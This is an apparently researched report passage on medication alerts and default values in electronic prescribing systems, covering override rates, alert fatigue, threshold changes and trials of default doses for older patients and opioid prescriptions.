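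An alert may also reach someone who is badly placed to judge it. In an earlier study, Baysari and colleagues observed and interviewed prescribers and found that the doctors who received alerts were often not the ones who had decided to prescribe the drug. The alerts did not lead them to discuss the order with their seniors. A junior doctor who assumes that a senior has thought about the dose can override an alert in good faith, and the senior may never learn that it appeared.

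Case reports like these can trace a chain of causes in more detail than alert records. A record would show that the UCSF pharmacist dismissed an alert, but not that the nurse decided against asking for help. But the reports depend on what people remember after learning that they have hurt someone, and their explanations may be tidier than their thinking was at the time.

A case report can't show how often such errors happen, because people write up only the rare orders that go badly wrong. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter argues that an error possible at one of America's best hospitals, with the best software available, could happen anywhere. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur. Wachter thinks computers have made care much safer overall.

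A case report also cannot establish that another design would have prevented the harm. In the UCSF overdose, a pharmacist had to approve the order and did, so a hard stop requiring a pharmacist's agreement might not have prevented it. The resident might have chosen milligrams if the unit field had been blank, but there is no way to test this.

### Pennsylvania's reports of default errors

Sparnon (2013), in *Spotlight on electronic health record errors*, analysed reports that hospitals and other facilities had sent to the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, an independent state agency. The analysts started with 1,249 reports from June 2004 to February 2013, according to I Advance Senior Care's *EHR default values could lead to medication errors*. They found the word "default" in 487 of them and judged that 324 were actually about default values in health record software.

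| What the analysts counted | Category | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Most common types of error, out of 324 reports | Wrong time | 200 |
| | Wrong dose | 71 |
| | Inappropriate use of an automatic stop | 28 |
| Most common sources of the wrong value, out of the 168 reports that indicated one | User did not change the default | 128 |
| | Software overwrote what the user had entered | 19 |
| | User left an entry incomplete and the software filled the gap | 16 |

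Wrong doses made up 22% of the reports and wrong times 62%, though timing errors can also cause overdoses. HealthExec's *Penn. Patient Safety Authority explores "default value" EHR errors* describes two cases in which patients needed treatment or another intervention. One patient received morphine too soon after the previous dose, and the other received a higher default dose of a muscle relaxant than intended.

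Failure to change a default accounts for about three-quarters of the reports that indicated a source, including the phenytoin error. In the 19 overwriting cases, the software replaced a value the user had entered, so a reminder to check the default before typing would not have helped unless the user also checked again afterwards. Nine reports also described defaults that were out of date with current practice, which suggests that hospitals need to review their defaults even when nobody has misused them.

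The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority (2013) advised facilities to consider whether their software lets users easily distinguish values they entered from values the system supplied. In the phenytoin case, a mark beside "three times daily" showing that nobody had chosen it might have caught the resident's attention.

About 97% of the events did no harm. Fierce Healthcare's *Inappropriate use of EHR default values harms patients* counts four that did, two of which required hospitalisation. That is about one event in a hundred, but the figure depends on which events people notice and report, so it doesn't show how often default errors hurt patients. The Hospitalist describes a review by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, of 120 events linked to health information technology between 2010 and mid-2013. The review included only events that involved death, serious harm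 or the risk of either, so it makes such errors look far more dangerous.

The Pennsylvania figures can't give an error rate either, because the analysts didn't know how many orders had a default or how many of those defaults were correct. Their search also missed any report that described a default error without using the word "default", such as one that said "wrong frequency selected".

Baysari and colleagues looked for errors in two commercial prescribing systems. Prescribers failed to change an incorrect default time 17 times per 100 admissions in one system and 3 times per 100 in the other. The difference suggests that system design affects how often this happens, though the hospitals using the systems may have differed in other ways. These were timing errors, so they don't show how often a default leads to a wrong amount.

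In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a 2026 survey of Swiss physicians, one respondent said the standard screen allowed dangerously high doses for newborns. Another had reactivated a paused order for the opioid hydromorphone without realising that a junior colleague had set the wrong dose, and thought an alert would have been very helpful. Other respondents complained of too many alerts.

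### A nurse who objected to an AI alert

At a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, a nurse's doubt changed what happened after an AI sepsis alert triggered a treatment protocol. The alert was not about a dose, and this description is based on the nurse's own account.

Adam Hart told Scientific American (*AI enters the exam room*) that he was helping in the emergency department a few years ago when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys might not handle the fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered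 dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

An earlier version, in Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, describes the patient receiving a slow infusion of fluids after the physician stepped in and doesn't mention dopamine. The hospital declined to discuss the case. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the model's developer as unknown and cites only the Scientific American article, so it adds no independent confirmation.

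The alert may have been right about sepsis, but Hart thought the standard treatment was unsafe for someone on dialysis. He had an advantage over the UCSF nurse, who had only a sense that the dose was too large, because he could point to a catheter and name the harm he feared. Even so, the first person he raised it with told him to carry on, and the treatment changed because a physician happened to overhear.

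## How clinicians respond to alerts in daily use

Order entry systems usually log each alert and the button the clinician pressed, so researchers can study responses to millions of routine alerts as well as the few that ended in harm. The logs show that clinicians override most dose alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates of 82% to 96.8% for dose alerts and 56.3% to 95.6% for interaction alerts, which warn that two drugs may be harmful together. Nearly all of these alerts came from hand-written rules rather than machine-learned models.

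### Override rates for dose and interaction alerts

In most of the hospitals studied, clinicians overrode more than 90% of dose alerts. The review by Poly and colleagues lists override rates of 82%, 92.1%, 93% and 96.8% for these alerts. It attributes the 82% to *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), but that study examined only alerts that clinicians had already overridden, so it is a poor source for an override rate. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) found that clinicians at two hospitals in Riyadh overrode 480,898 of 491,830 dose alerts, or 97.8%, over two and a half years.

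Far more studies cover interaction alerts than dose alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, report an average override rate of 79.8%. Individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the average is a poor guide to the rate at any one hospital. A much-cited 2018 study by Nanji and colleagues covers one American teaching hospital, where staff overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019). Poly and colleagues list the study's override rates as 68.2% for interaction alerts and 81.9% for allergy alerts, with no figure for dose-range alerts.

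Acceptance rates vary partly because some hospitals let through more trivial alerts than others. The Boston network that Slight and colleagues studied had removed unimportant interaction alerts, and clinicians accepted 40% of those that remained. *OntoPharma* reports that clinicians accepted 46.6% of 388 maximum-dose alerts. The software in that study produced 823 alerts of all kinds for 1,046 patients, whereas the Riyadh hospitals' software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients.

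These hospitals differ in many other ways, so a change within one hospital is better evidence. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, compared a system that a hospital's own staff had tailored with the commercial one that replaced it. Clinicians got far more alerts from the commercial system and overrode far more.

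The rate also depends on what researchers count as an override. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a Korean team found that many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert later placed the same order again, so it counted an alert as overridden if the identical prescription reappeared within 48 hours. Most logs record only the first click, so they may overstate acceptance. Observing clinicians directly avoids some of these problems but yields small samples. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three English cardiology wards override 69% of 199 alerts.

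### How reviewers judge an override

To find out whether overrides are reasonable, researchers read the patients' records for a sample of them. Usually two reviewers, often pharmacists, independently compare each order with written criteria based on guidelines and earlier studies, then settle disagreements by discussion or ask a third person. Poly and colleagues found very good agreement between reviewers, with kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97. (Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance, and 1 when they always agree.) But reviewers can agree closely even if their criteria are too strict or too lenient.

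The criteria for judging whether an override was appropriate vary a good deal. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides*, reviewers called a dose override inappropriate if the published literature didn't support the dose, even allowing for the patient's condition. They called an interaction override inappropriate if the combination put the patient at risk of the harm in question, however rare that harm was. By this standard all 15 interaction overrides were inappropriate, which is the source of the 0% in Poly and colleagues' range of 0% to 95% for appropriate overrides of interaction alerts. Other reviewers accept "will monitor as recommended" as a good reason if the record supports it, and they might have judged some of the same overrides appropriate.

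Estimates of the share of dose alert overrides that were appropriate range from 43.9% to 88.8%. Both figures come from intensive care studies with the same lead author, conducted over nearly the same months. The gap more likely reflects which dose alerts each study sampled and the criteria its reviewers used than a difference in how carefully doctors prescribed.

Some types of override look much worse than others. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers alerts about drugs that should be avoided or given at a lower dose when a patient has poor kidney function. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of these alerts, and reviewers judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides appropriate. Most of the appropriate overrides involved a temporary drop in kidney function.

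| Study | Type of alert | Overridden | Sampled overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alsaidan and colleagues | Dose range | 97.8% | 32 of 36 (89%) |
| Alsaidan and colleagues | Interaction | 97.3% | 31 of 37 (84%) |
| Slight and colleagues | Interaction | 60% | 338 of 496 (68%) |
| *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* | Kidney function | 78.2% | 85 of 289 (29%) |

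Clinicians overrode a larger share of the Riyadh dose alerts than of the kidney alerts, but far fewer of those overrides were inappropriate. If the samples are representative, every 100 dose alerts in Riyadh led to about 11 inappropriate overrides, compared with about 55 for every 100 kidney alerts. A hospital that judged safety by override rates alone would focus on the wrong alerts. EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* describes a hospital where users overrode every kidney alert. That is alarming if those alerts were as accurate as the ones in the outpatient study, but much less so if most were false.

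Doctors using the Riyadh software had to combine tablets of different strengths to prescribe 9 mg of the blood thinner warfarin, which could trigger a dose alert and several duplicate-drug alerts for one correct prescription. Reviewers found that only 22 of the 36 sampled dose alerts had followed the software's rules.

Four of the 36 dose overrides reviewed were inappropriate. The same share of all 480,898 would be about 53,000, although a sample of 36 allows only a rough estimate. The Riyadh hospitals also had a dose alert for vincristine, the cancer drug for which the Leapfrog Group recommends a hard stop against injection into the spine. The alert fired only 17 times, and clinicians overrode it 16 times. Reviewers examined 11 of those overrides and judged four inappropriate. Few clinicians can have tired of such a rare alert, but every alert in the system was a soft stop, and they may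 have dismissed this one out of the same habit as the rest.

Clinicians can have a high share of appropriate overrides without reading the alerts, because reviewers judge the order itself. With the first check in the earlier table of alert accuracy, a clinician who dismissed every alert unread would be right 92% of the time, slightly above the Riyadh figure for dose alerts. To measure attention, researchers would need to review accepted alerts as well as overridden ones and calculate how often clinicians accept true alerts and override false ones.

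Few studies follow patients to see whether overrides harm them. Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review did, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events. This suggests that reviewers can identify riskier orders. Wong and colleagues, however, found no harm after 43 overrides of interaction alerts in the most serious class, "contraindicated". With only 43 cases, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 7%.

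### What clinicians enter as reasons

Hospitals can learn little from many of the reasons that clinicians record when they override alerts. In Riyadh, clinicians were asked to choose a reason from a menu and could then add free text. They chose "no overridden reason selected" for 37.7% of overrides and "physician approved override" for another 43.4%, which only repeats that a physician overrode the alert.

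Alsaidan and colleagues also read the free text, which clinicians entered for fewer than one override in 200. About 68% of these entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". A few of the others would help someone reviewing the order, such as a reference to the hospital's protocol for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Some clinicians clearly do type nonsense to get past a required field, as predicted in an earlier section. Trials can show whether requiring a reason changes orders, but this study can't because it had no comparison group.

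Even when the reasons doctors enter make sense, they may be untrue or impossible to check. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons in both reviews, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found that it gave little insight into alert fatigue. It describes a plan, but a reader of the log can't tell whether the doctor carried it out.

The reason "inaccurate warning" is easier to test against the patient's record, because the warning either applied or it didn't. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* did this in six intensive care units at an American hospital. Clinicians could override without giving a reason, and they chose this one for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. The reviewers agreed with the clinician in 21 of 30 dose cases. In the other nine, the record contradicted the stated reason. It also did so for all 15 interaction alerts, though the strict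 criteria for those made agreement unlikely. (Poly and colleagues give the dose result as 85%, but 21 of 30 is 70%.)

The 21 correct complaints identified faults the hospital could fix. Some dose alerts didn't account for dialysis, which changes how much of a drug the body clears. Others flagged the hospital's own protocols for replacing minerals such as potassium. A recorded reason can therefore be valuable when it is specific and somebody checks it. However, only 22 of the 493 clinicians who overrode alerts ever recorded such a complaint, so a hospital that waited for these complaints would miss most of its bad alerts.

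Clinicians who must enter a comment to override an alert may still make a poor decision. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* examined 11,350 overridden "red" alerts, all of which required a comment, at a hospital in Jeddah. Of these, 41% were dose alerts. Both prescribers and pharmacists were less likely to respond appropriately to dose alerts than to allergy alerts.

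### What happens when a hospital moves the threshold

A hospital can change how many dose alerts clinicians see, even if prescribing stays the same, by adjusting the threshold at which alerts fire. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, measured how often all of its vendor's dose alerts would fire by having the software log them without showing them. They fired on 104,098 of 834,911 orders, or about one in eight.

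Kaelber (2020), in *Your alert management questions answered*, explains how MetroHealth, where he oversees health informatics, reduced its dose alerts. The team turned off every alert for a dose that was too low. It then raised the limits for single and daily doses from 100% of the recommended maximum to 125%, which removed almost half of the high-dose alerts. Next, it found that 22 drugs accounted for 75% of dose alerts and set new limits for each one. Saiyed, Davis and Kaelber (2019), in *Differences, Opportunities, and Strategies in Drug Alert Optimization*, add that MetroHealth also dropped alerts triggered by missing information and stopped alerting clinicians to one or two extra doses a day. By early 2017, dose alerts fired about 3 times per 100 orders.

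Many of the original alerts seem to have been pointless. An antacid triggered the most single-dose alerts. The vendor's limit for the sleeping pill zolpidem was 5 mg, although 10 mg is also a standard dose. Raising such limits does little harm, and a 25% margin would still catch the twentyfold overdose in the invented case and the 38½-fold overdose at UCSF.

Other changes carry more risk. Kaelber argues that doses that are too low rarely cause adverse drug events. That may be true of events caused by the drug itself, but a patient with epilepsy who gets a third of the intended phenytoin could have a seizure. MetroHealth's new single-dose limit for the sedative lorazepam was 30 mg, so a 2 mg order mistakenly entered as 20 mg would not exceed it. For acetaminophen (paracetamol), the team replaced a weight-based limit with a flat 1,000 mg. If that limit also applied to children, a 10 kg toddler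 could receive an adult's dose without any alert.

CaroMont Health in North Carolina instead turned off alerts about daily totals and dose frequency, and fixed the alert settings for the two drugs with the most needless alerts. Its dose alerts fell from 14,199 in three months to 7,768. But the phenytoin prescription in the previous section was wrong only in its frequency, and therefore in its daily total, so it might not have triggered an alert under CaroMont's settings.

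Neither health system reported how many real errors its changes let through. Saiyed and colleagues expected clinicians to pay more attention to the remaining alerts but didn't test this. Clinicians still overrode more than 90% of medication alerts.

Reductions elsewhere have varied. *Effect of modifying dose alerts in an electronic health record* describes a health system that reviewed the five drugs that most often triggered its dose alerts and cut total dose alerts by only 3.6%. At Valley Children's, a hospital in California, clinicians were spending more than 140 hours a month on alerts of all kinds. Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) reports that over two years the hospital more than halved the number of alerts and cut the time spent on them by 55%. The time saved is a benefit even if staff read the remaining alerts no more closely than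 before.

*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) measured how clinicians responded to the remaining interaction alerts after a hospital removed some of them, though it did not cover dose alerts. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing interaction alerts of "intermediate" severity and kept the "severe" ones. The share of drug orders that triggered any of the alerts studied fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. The researchers then looked at orders that had triggered only one alert, so they could tell which alert the clinician was responding to.

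| Type of alert | Accepted in the 5 months before | Accepted in the 5 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

Acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9% after intermediate alerts were removed, but clinicians may not have changed their behavior. The earlier figure combines intermediate and severe alerts, which the researchers couldn't separate. If a quarter of the alerts had been severe, and clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, the average would have been 2.1%. Removing the intermediate alerts would then have raised it to 3.9% without any change in behavior.

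The other rows are a fairer test of whether clinicians were tired of interruptions, because the hospital had not changed those alerts. If clinicians had been tired of them, fewer interaction alerts should have made them more attentive to duplicate and allergy alerts. Acceptance of duplicate alerts stayed the same, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell slightly. Five months may be too short for people to lose the habit of dismissing alerts, particularly when one order in six still triggered at least one. Clinicians also accepted 223 fewer interaction alerts than before, and some of those may have been worth acting on.

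### Workload, repeated alerts and long shifts

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations of alert fatigue, overload and desensitisation, in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, which included about 1.3 million reminders, such as those to give a vaccine, and about 326,000 drug interaction and allergy alerts. They left out dose alerts and other types because clinicians overrode nearly all of them.

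Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept reminders for each additional one they received per visit, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept 14% with one more per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was five percentage points higher. But clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept reminders.

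Ancker and colleagues take this as support for the idea that overload comes from the number of alerts and how little information they contain, not from the amount of work. But they measured work by the number of patients or visits in a year, which doesn't show which days were busy, so they didn't test whether responses get worse on busy days. The effect of repetition also has another possible explanation. Even a doctor who isn't tired has good reason to dismiss a second reminder about a vaccine that the patient has already discussed and refused.

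To check for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each. If clinicians had slowly tuned the reminders out, acceptance should have fallen over time, but it didn't. However, these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have learned to ignore reminders in general long before these six were introduced. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

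Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so a further fall in acceptance would be almost impossible to detect. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% and physicians 0.2%. Almost a third of the drug alerts repeated an earlier one for the same patient within the year. Showing a clinician the same warning about a patient only once would remove many of these repeats, with little risk as long as the patient's condition and dose hadn't changed.

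The study of kidney alerts shows a similar pattern among individual prescribers. The 40 who had received more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for those who had received fewer. Reviewers judged the most frequent overriders' decisions slightly less appropriate than other people's, which counts against the explanation that they were specialists with many kidney patients and good reason to override more often.

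Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it to do something else. Time pressure made this worse. Some said they felt little fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. Surveys could therefore show low alert fatigue in a hospital where everyone ignores the alerts.

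Heavy workloads may also lead to more wrong orders. In *Associations of physicians’ prescribing experience, work hours, and workload with prescription errors*, Leviatan, Oberman and colleagues (2020) analysed about 1.65 million orders by 1,066 physicians at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. They counted an order as an error if it was flagged by MedAware, a machine-learning system that looks for orders that are unusual for the patient. MedAware flagged 3,738 orders (0.23%), about a third of them for unusual doses.

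Leviatan and colleagues found that physicians were 8.2 times as likely to err on high-workload shifts. That figure compares the share of shifts with an error, 5.19% against 0.63%, and a busy shift contains more orders that could go wrong. If 0.23% of orders were wrong whatever the workload, a shift with 3 orders would have a 0.7% chance of containing an error and a shift with 20 orders a 4.5% chance. The number of orders could therefore explain most of the eightfold difference. After adjustment for other factors, the error rate was 1.39 times as high when a physician wrote more than 13 prescriptions in a shift, 1.38 times as high on a second consecutive shift and 1.40 times as high on a third.

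Unfamiliarity with the drug mattered much more. Physicians who had ordered a drug fewer than six times had 2.81 times the error rate of those who had ordered it more often. Dose errors made up 46% of the errors in a physician's first five orders for a drug, compared with 30% in later orders. How long the physician had worked at the hospital made no clear difference.

These results depend on how accurately the software flags errors, because Leviatan and colleagues did not check each flagged order against the patient's record. MedAware's maker partly funded the study. Physicians tend to order unfamiliar drugs for unusual patients, so the system may flag more first-time orders even when they are right. The study counted suspected errors, so it doesn't show whether tired physicians override more alerts.

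If the link with unfamiliar drugs is real, an alert deserves more attention from physicians who are new to the drug. If they got 2.81 times as many orders wrong, the first check in the earlier table would be right about 21% of the time for them, instead of 8%. A hospital could set a tighter threshold for a physician's first few orders of a drug and a looser one for physicians who order it every day.

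## Studies of preselected doses and orders

A default dose that suits most adults can be too high for an 80-year-old, because older people clear many drugs more slowly and fall more easily when sedated. In *High-Risk Medications in Hospitalized Elderly Adults*, Blachman, Leipzig and colleagues (2017) compared a large city hospital's default doses of sedatives, opioids and similar drugs with the doses recommended for older patients. The default was too high for 12 of the 29 drugs.

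They also examined 328 falls by patients aged 65 or over. In 62% of them, the patient had received at least one of these drugs in the previous 24 hours. For benzodiazepines and related sleeping pills, the dose was above the recommendation in 29 of 51 cases. Without a comparison group of patients who didn't fall, these figures can't show that the doses caused the falls, or that the defaults caused the doses. But two researchers interviewed for HealthDay's *Electronic in hospital prescribing trouble for older adults* thought doctors pressed for time may take the default. If so, lowering the default should lower the doses patients get.

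Several hospitals have tried preselecting doses and orders. In the studies below, people rather than AI models chose all the defaults, and most studies changed the order screen without adding an alert.

### Lower default doses for older patients

One of the two researchers, Josh Peterson, had already tested the idea. In *Guided prescription of psychotropic medications for geriatric inpatients* (2005), Peterson and colleagues had the order entry system guide doctors towards recommended doses of drugs that act on the brain. The share of orders at the recommended daily dose rose from 19% to 29%, and the share at ten times that dose fell from 5% to 2.8%. Patients whose doctors used the guidance had 0.28 falls per 100 days in hospital, against 0.64 for the others. Chance may account for part of this difference, which is large for a modest change in doses. Lower doses of sedatives should also have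 reduced the number of days patients spent confused or drowsy, but the guidance made no difference to that.

*Physicians' response to guided geriatric dosing* (2007) is the closest thing to a randomised test of default doses. It covers 9,111 orders by 778 clinicians for 2,981 patients. For 88 drugs, the software showed one group a tailored message and a list of recommended starting doses and frequencies. That group chose the recommended dose in 28.6% of orders, compared with 24.1% in the control group. The typical order was 2.5 times the recommended dose with the guidance and 3 times without it.

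Doctors who ignored the list may have been right to do so, because it gave starting doses, and a patient who has taken a sleeping pill for years may need more than someone just starting it. The trial also tested the message and the list together, so it can't separate the effect of a convenient dose from the effect of advice.

Drago, Sharpe and De Lima (2020), in *Safer prescribing for hospitalized older adults*, studied a similar tool for patients aged 75 or over at an Oregon hospital. They partly blamed excessive doses on defaults that ignored age. After the hospital introduced the tool, doses moved closer to the recommendations, and both the average dose and the daily total fell. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital could have contributed.

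Mozer, Madden and colleagues (2022) chose drugs more carefully for their University of Chicago study, *Tailoring the electronic health record to reduce inappropriate prescribing*. The hospital had lowered the defaults for 14 drugs in 2018, but doctors ordered some of them so rarely that any effect was hard to detect. The team then measured prescribing of 20 other drugs for a year and picked six that doctors ordered often and that exceeded the recommended limits in more than 5% of orders.

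The new defaults, which took effect in July 2020 for patients aged 65 or over, were short lists of doses and frequencies. For injections of the antipsychotic haloperidol, the screen had previously listed 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 mg, as often as every three hours. The new list had only 0.5 and 1 mg, no more often than every eight hours. Doctors could still enter other doses and frequencies, and they received no training on the change.

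The share of orders above the limits fell from 42% of 755 in the year before to 35% of 945 in the year after. It fell for haloperidol, the painkiller ibuprofen and the anti-nausea drug metoclopramide, and did not change for meclizine, which treats dizziness. It rose from 61% to 66% for the painkiller naproxen and from 8% to 10% for morphine, though chance could explain both increases.

With rates that far apart, the overall figure would fall if doctors ordered more morphine and less naproxen. Such a shift can't explain the improvement within three of the drugs, but it makes the 7-point drop only a rough measure of how much prescribing changed. Mozer and colleagues also counted an "as needed" order as if the patient had taken every permitted dose, so changing "every four hours" to "every eight hours" halves the recorded daily total even if the patient takes one tablet either way.

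The drop was about 6 points for both Black and white patients. It was statistically significant only for Black patients, but they accounted for about two-thirds of the orders. The difference in significance is therefore not evidence that the defaults helped one group more.

### Forty-six months in a Chinese hospital

Wang (2026), in *Immediate reductions, uncertain durability*, followed prescribing errors for much longer, from October 2022 to July 2026, in the outpatient departments of a large Chinese hospital. The hospital changed its software to fill in a conservatively low dose by default and to put the routes recommended in a drug's package insert, such as by mouth or by injection, at the top of the menu.

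Wang used an interrupted time series. This method estimates the trend in errors before a change, then measures how far the error rate jumped at the change and whether its slope differed afterward. Wang counted errors each month and adjusted for the number of prescriptions, so that months with more prescriptions would not appear more error-prone.

Out-of-range dose errors immediately fell by 39.3% (plausible range 12% to 58%), and route errors fell by 46.3%. Both then began to rise slowly again. Wang reports the trend after each change and its ratio to the trend before, so dividing the trend by the ratio gives the earlier trend.

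| | Dose errors | Route errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trend before the new default | Falling about 5% a month | Falling about 2.6% a month |
| Immediate drop | 39.3% | 46.3% |
| Trend afterwards | Rising 0.9% a month | Rising 2.5% a month |
| Time for the rate to return to its level just before the change | About 56 months | About 25 months |
| Time for the rate to reach where the earlier trend would have taken it | About 8 months | About 12 months |

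The last two rows show that the benefit depends on what would have happened without the new defaults. If dose errors would have stayed level, the benefit lasts more than four years. If they would have kept falling by 5% a month, the benefit is gone in about eight months, and the hospital then has more errors than it would have had without the change. Few hospitals could sustain a 5% monthly fall, which halves the error rate in little more than a year, so the truth is probably somewhere in between. Most of the statistical uncertainty also comes from the trend before the change. For dose errors, the data are compatible with no change in slope.

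Seasonal patterns could also make the effect appear to fade. Errors may rise every winter, when clinics see more infections, or whenever a new group of junior doctors starts. If the months after the change included more of these periods, the slope would tilt upwards. Wang therefore added smooth yearly waves to the model to absorb any regular cycle. This weakened the evidence of fading for route errors. The p-value for the change in slope (the chance of seeing a change at least that large if the true slope had stayed the same) rose from 0.024 to between 0.084 and 0.112, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. For dose errors, the p-value fell slightly, from 0.151 to about 0.10, and was not significant before or after the adjustment. The data also did not support Wang's expectation that the two defaults would differ in how well they lasted.

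The immediate drop is harder to dismiss, though Wang had no comparison hospital. A training campaign or a new pharmacist check in the same month would produce the same drop. If the defaults were changed after an unusually bad run of errors, the rate would probably have improved anyway. Counting out-of-range doses also misses doses that are within the range but too low for the patient, and a conservative default is likely to produce some of those. Wang's advice that hospitals schedule regular reviews of their defaults makes sense whether or not the effect fades.

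Researchers can test a tool by turning it on and off in the same hospital and comparing the periods, as in the earlier study of platelet tests. In *Guided medication dosing for elderly emergency patients using real-time, computerized decision support*, Griffey, Lo and colleagues (2012) alternated blocks of six or seven weeks with and without dose guidance for older patients in an emergency department.

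A New York trial applied the same principle to default doses at ten hospital sites. According to the registry entry for Mount Sinai's *An Intuitive, Non-intrusive, Approach to Reduce Patient Harm From Inappropriate Dosing* (NCT05218343), five sites would start with new defaults for eight high-risk drugs while the other five kept the old ones, and then the two groups would swap. For patients aged 65 or over, the new defaults changed which dose and frequency appeared first on the screen. Because every site tries both settings, and both are always in use somewhere, differences between hospitals or a general trend are unlikely to be mistaken for an effect of the defaults. However, doctors who get used to the lower dose may keep choosing it after their site switches back, which would make the new default look less effective than it is.

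The trial ran from February to August 2022 and included 8,640 patients. Mount Sinai last updated the registry entry in March 2023, when it expected to finish the analysis that spring. As of December 2026, searches by title, investigator and registration number had found no published results. This is a serious gap because no other study of default doses combines random assignment with so many hospitals. Disappointing trials are more likely to go unpublished, but successful ones also go unpublished when researchers change jobs or funding runs out.

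### How many opioid tablets

The best randomised evidence on defaults in prescribing concerns how many opioid tablets a patient takes home. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that Montoy and colleagues ran at two Californian emergency departments. Every four weeks for 20 weeks, each department got a randomly chosen default of 5, 10 or 15 tablets, or a blank field. MDedge's *Default EMR settings can influence opioid prescribing* reports that, across 4,320 prescriptions by 104 clinicians, each extra tablet in the default added 0.19 tablets to the prescription, or about two tablets for every ten.

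The effect was not perfectly regular. According to HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount Prescribed Opioids*, a default of 5 tablets led to prescriptions 1.8 tablets smaller than a default of 10 did, and also 1.8 smaller than a default of 15 did. Prescriptions were 1.4 tablets larger with a default of 10 than with a default of 12, but 12 was one department's ordinary setting, used before and after the experiment. That comparison was therefore not randomized, and the department's habits could explain the difference.

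Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, ran a larger trial in the Bronx. They randomly assigned 32 primary care clinics and four emergency departments to a default of 10 tablets or to their existing settings, usually 30 tablets or a blank. The trial included 21,331 patients with a new opioid prescription. The 10-tablet default raised the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points and cut the average prescription by about two tablets.

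At the clinics with the new default, the share of small prescriptions rose by 16 points, from 38% to 54%. It also rose by 8 points, from 28% to 36%, at the control clinics, where nothing had changed, because doctors everywhere were becoming more cautious with opioids. About half of the increase would therefore have happened anyway, and a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the default's effect. The studies by Drago, Mozer and Wang had no control clinics, so any general move towards safer prescribing would have made their defaults look more effective than they were.

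Bachhuber and colleagues also provide the strongest evidence that the effect of a default can last. Relative to the other clinics, the share of small prescriptions at clinics with the new default was 2 points higher in months 7 to 18 than in months 1 to 6. This fits with how defaults work, since a default has an effect even if nobody notices it, whereas an alert has to get the clinician's attention every time. A systematic review covered by EHRIntelligence found that every study of a changed default in health records reported a positive effect over its whole study period, though this may partly reflect which studies get published.

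Removing a default has given less consistent results. In *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, a 2026 before-and-after study, an emergency department removed a default of 20 tablets and left prescribers to choose the quantity. Prescriptions shrank by 15% on average, but those by surgical residents and by the surgeons' physician assistants and nurse practitioners did not shrink significantly. These prescribers may have kept entering 20 because it suited their patients or because they were used to seeing it.

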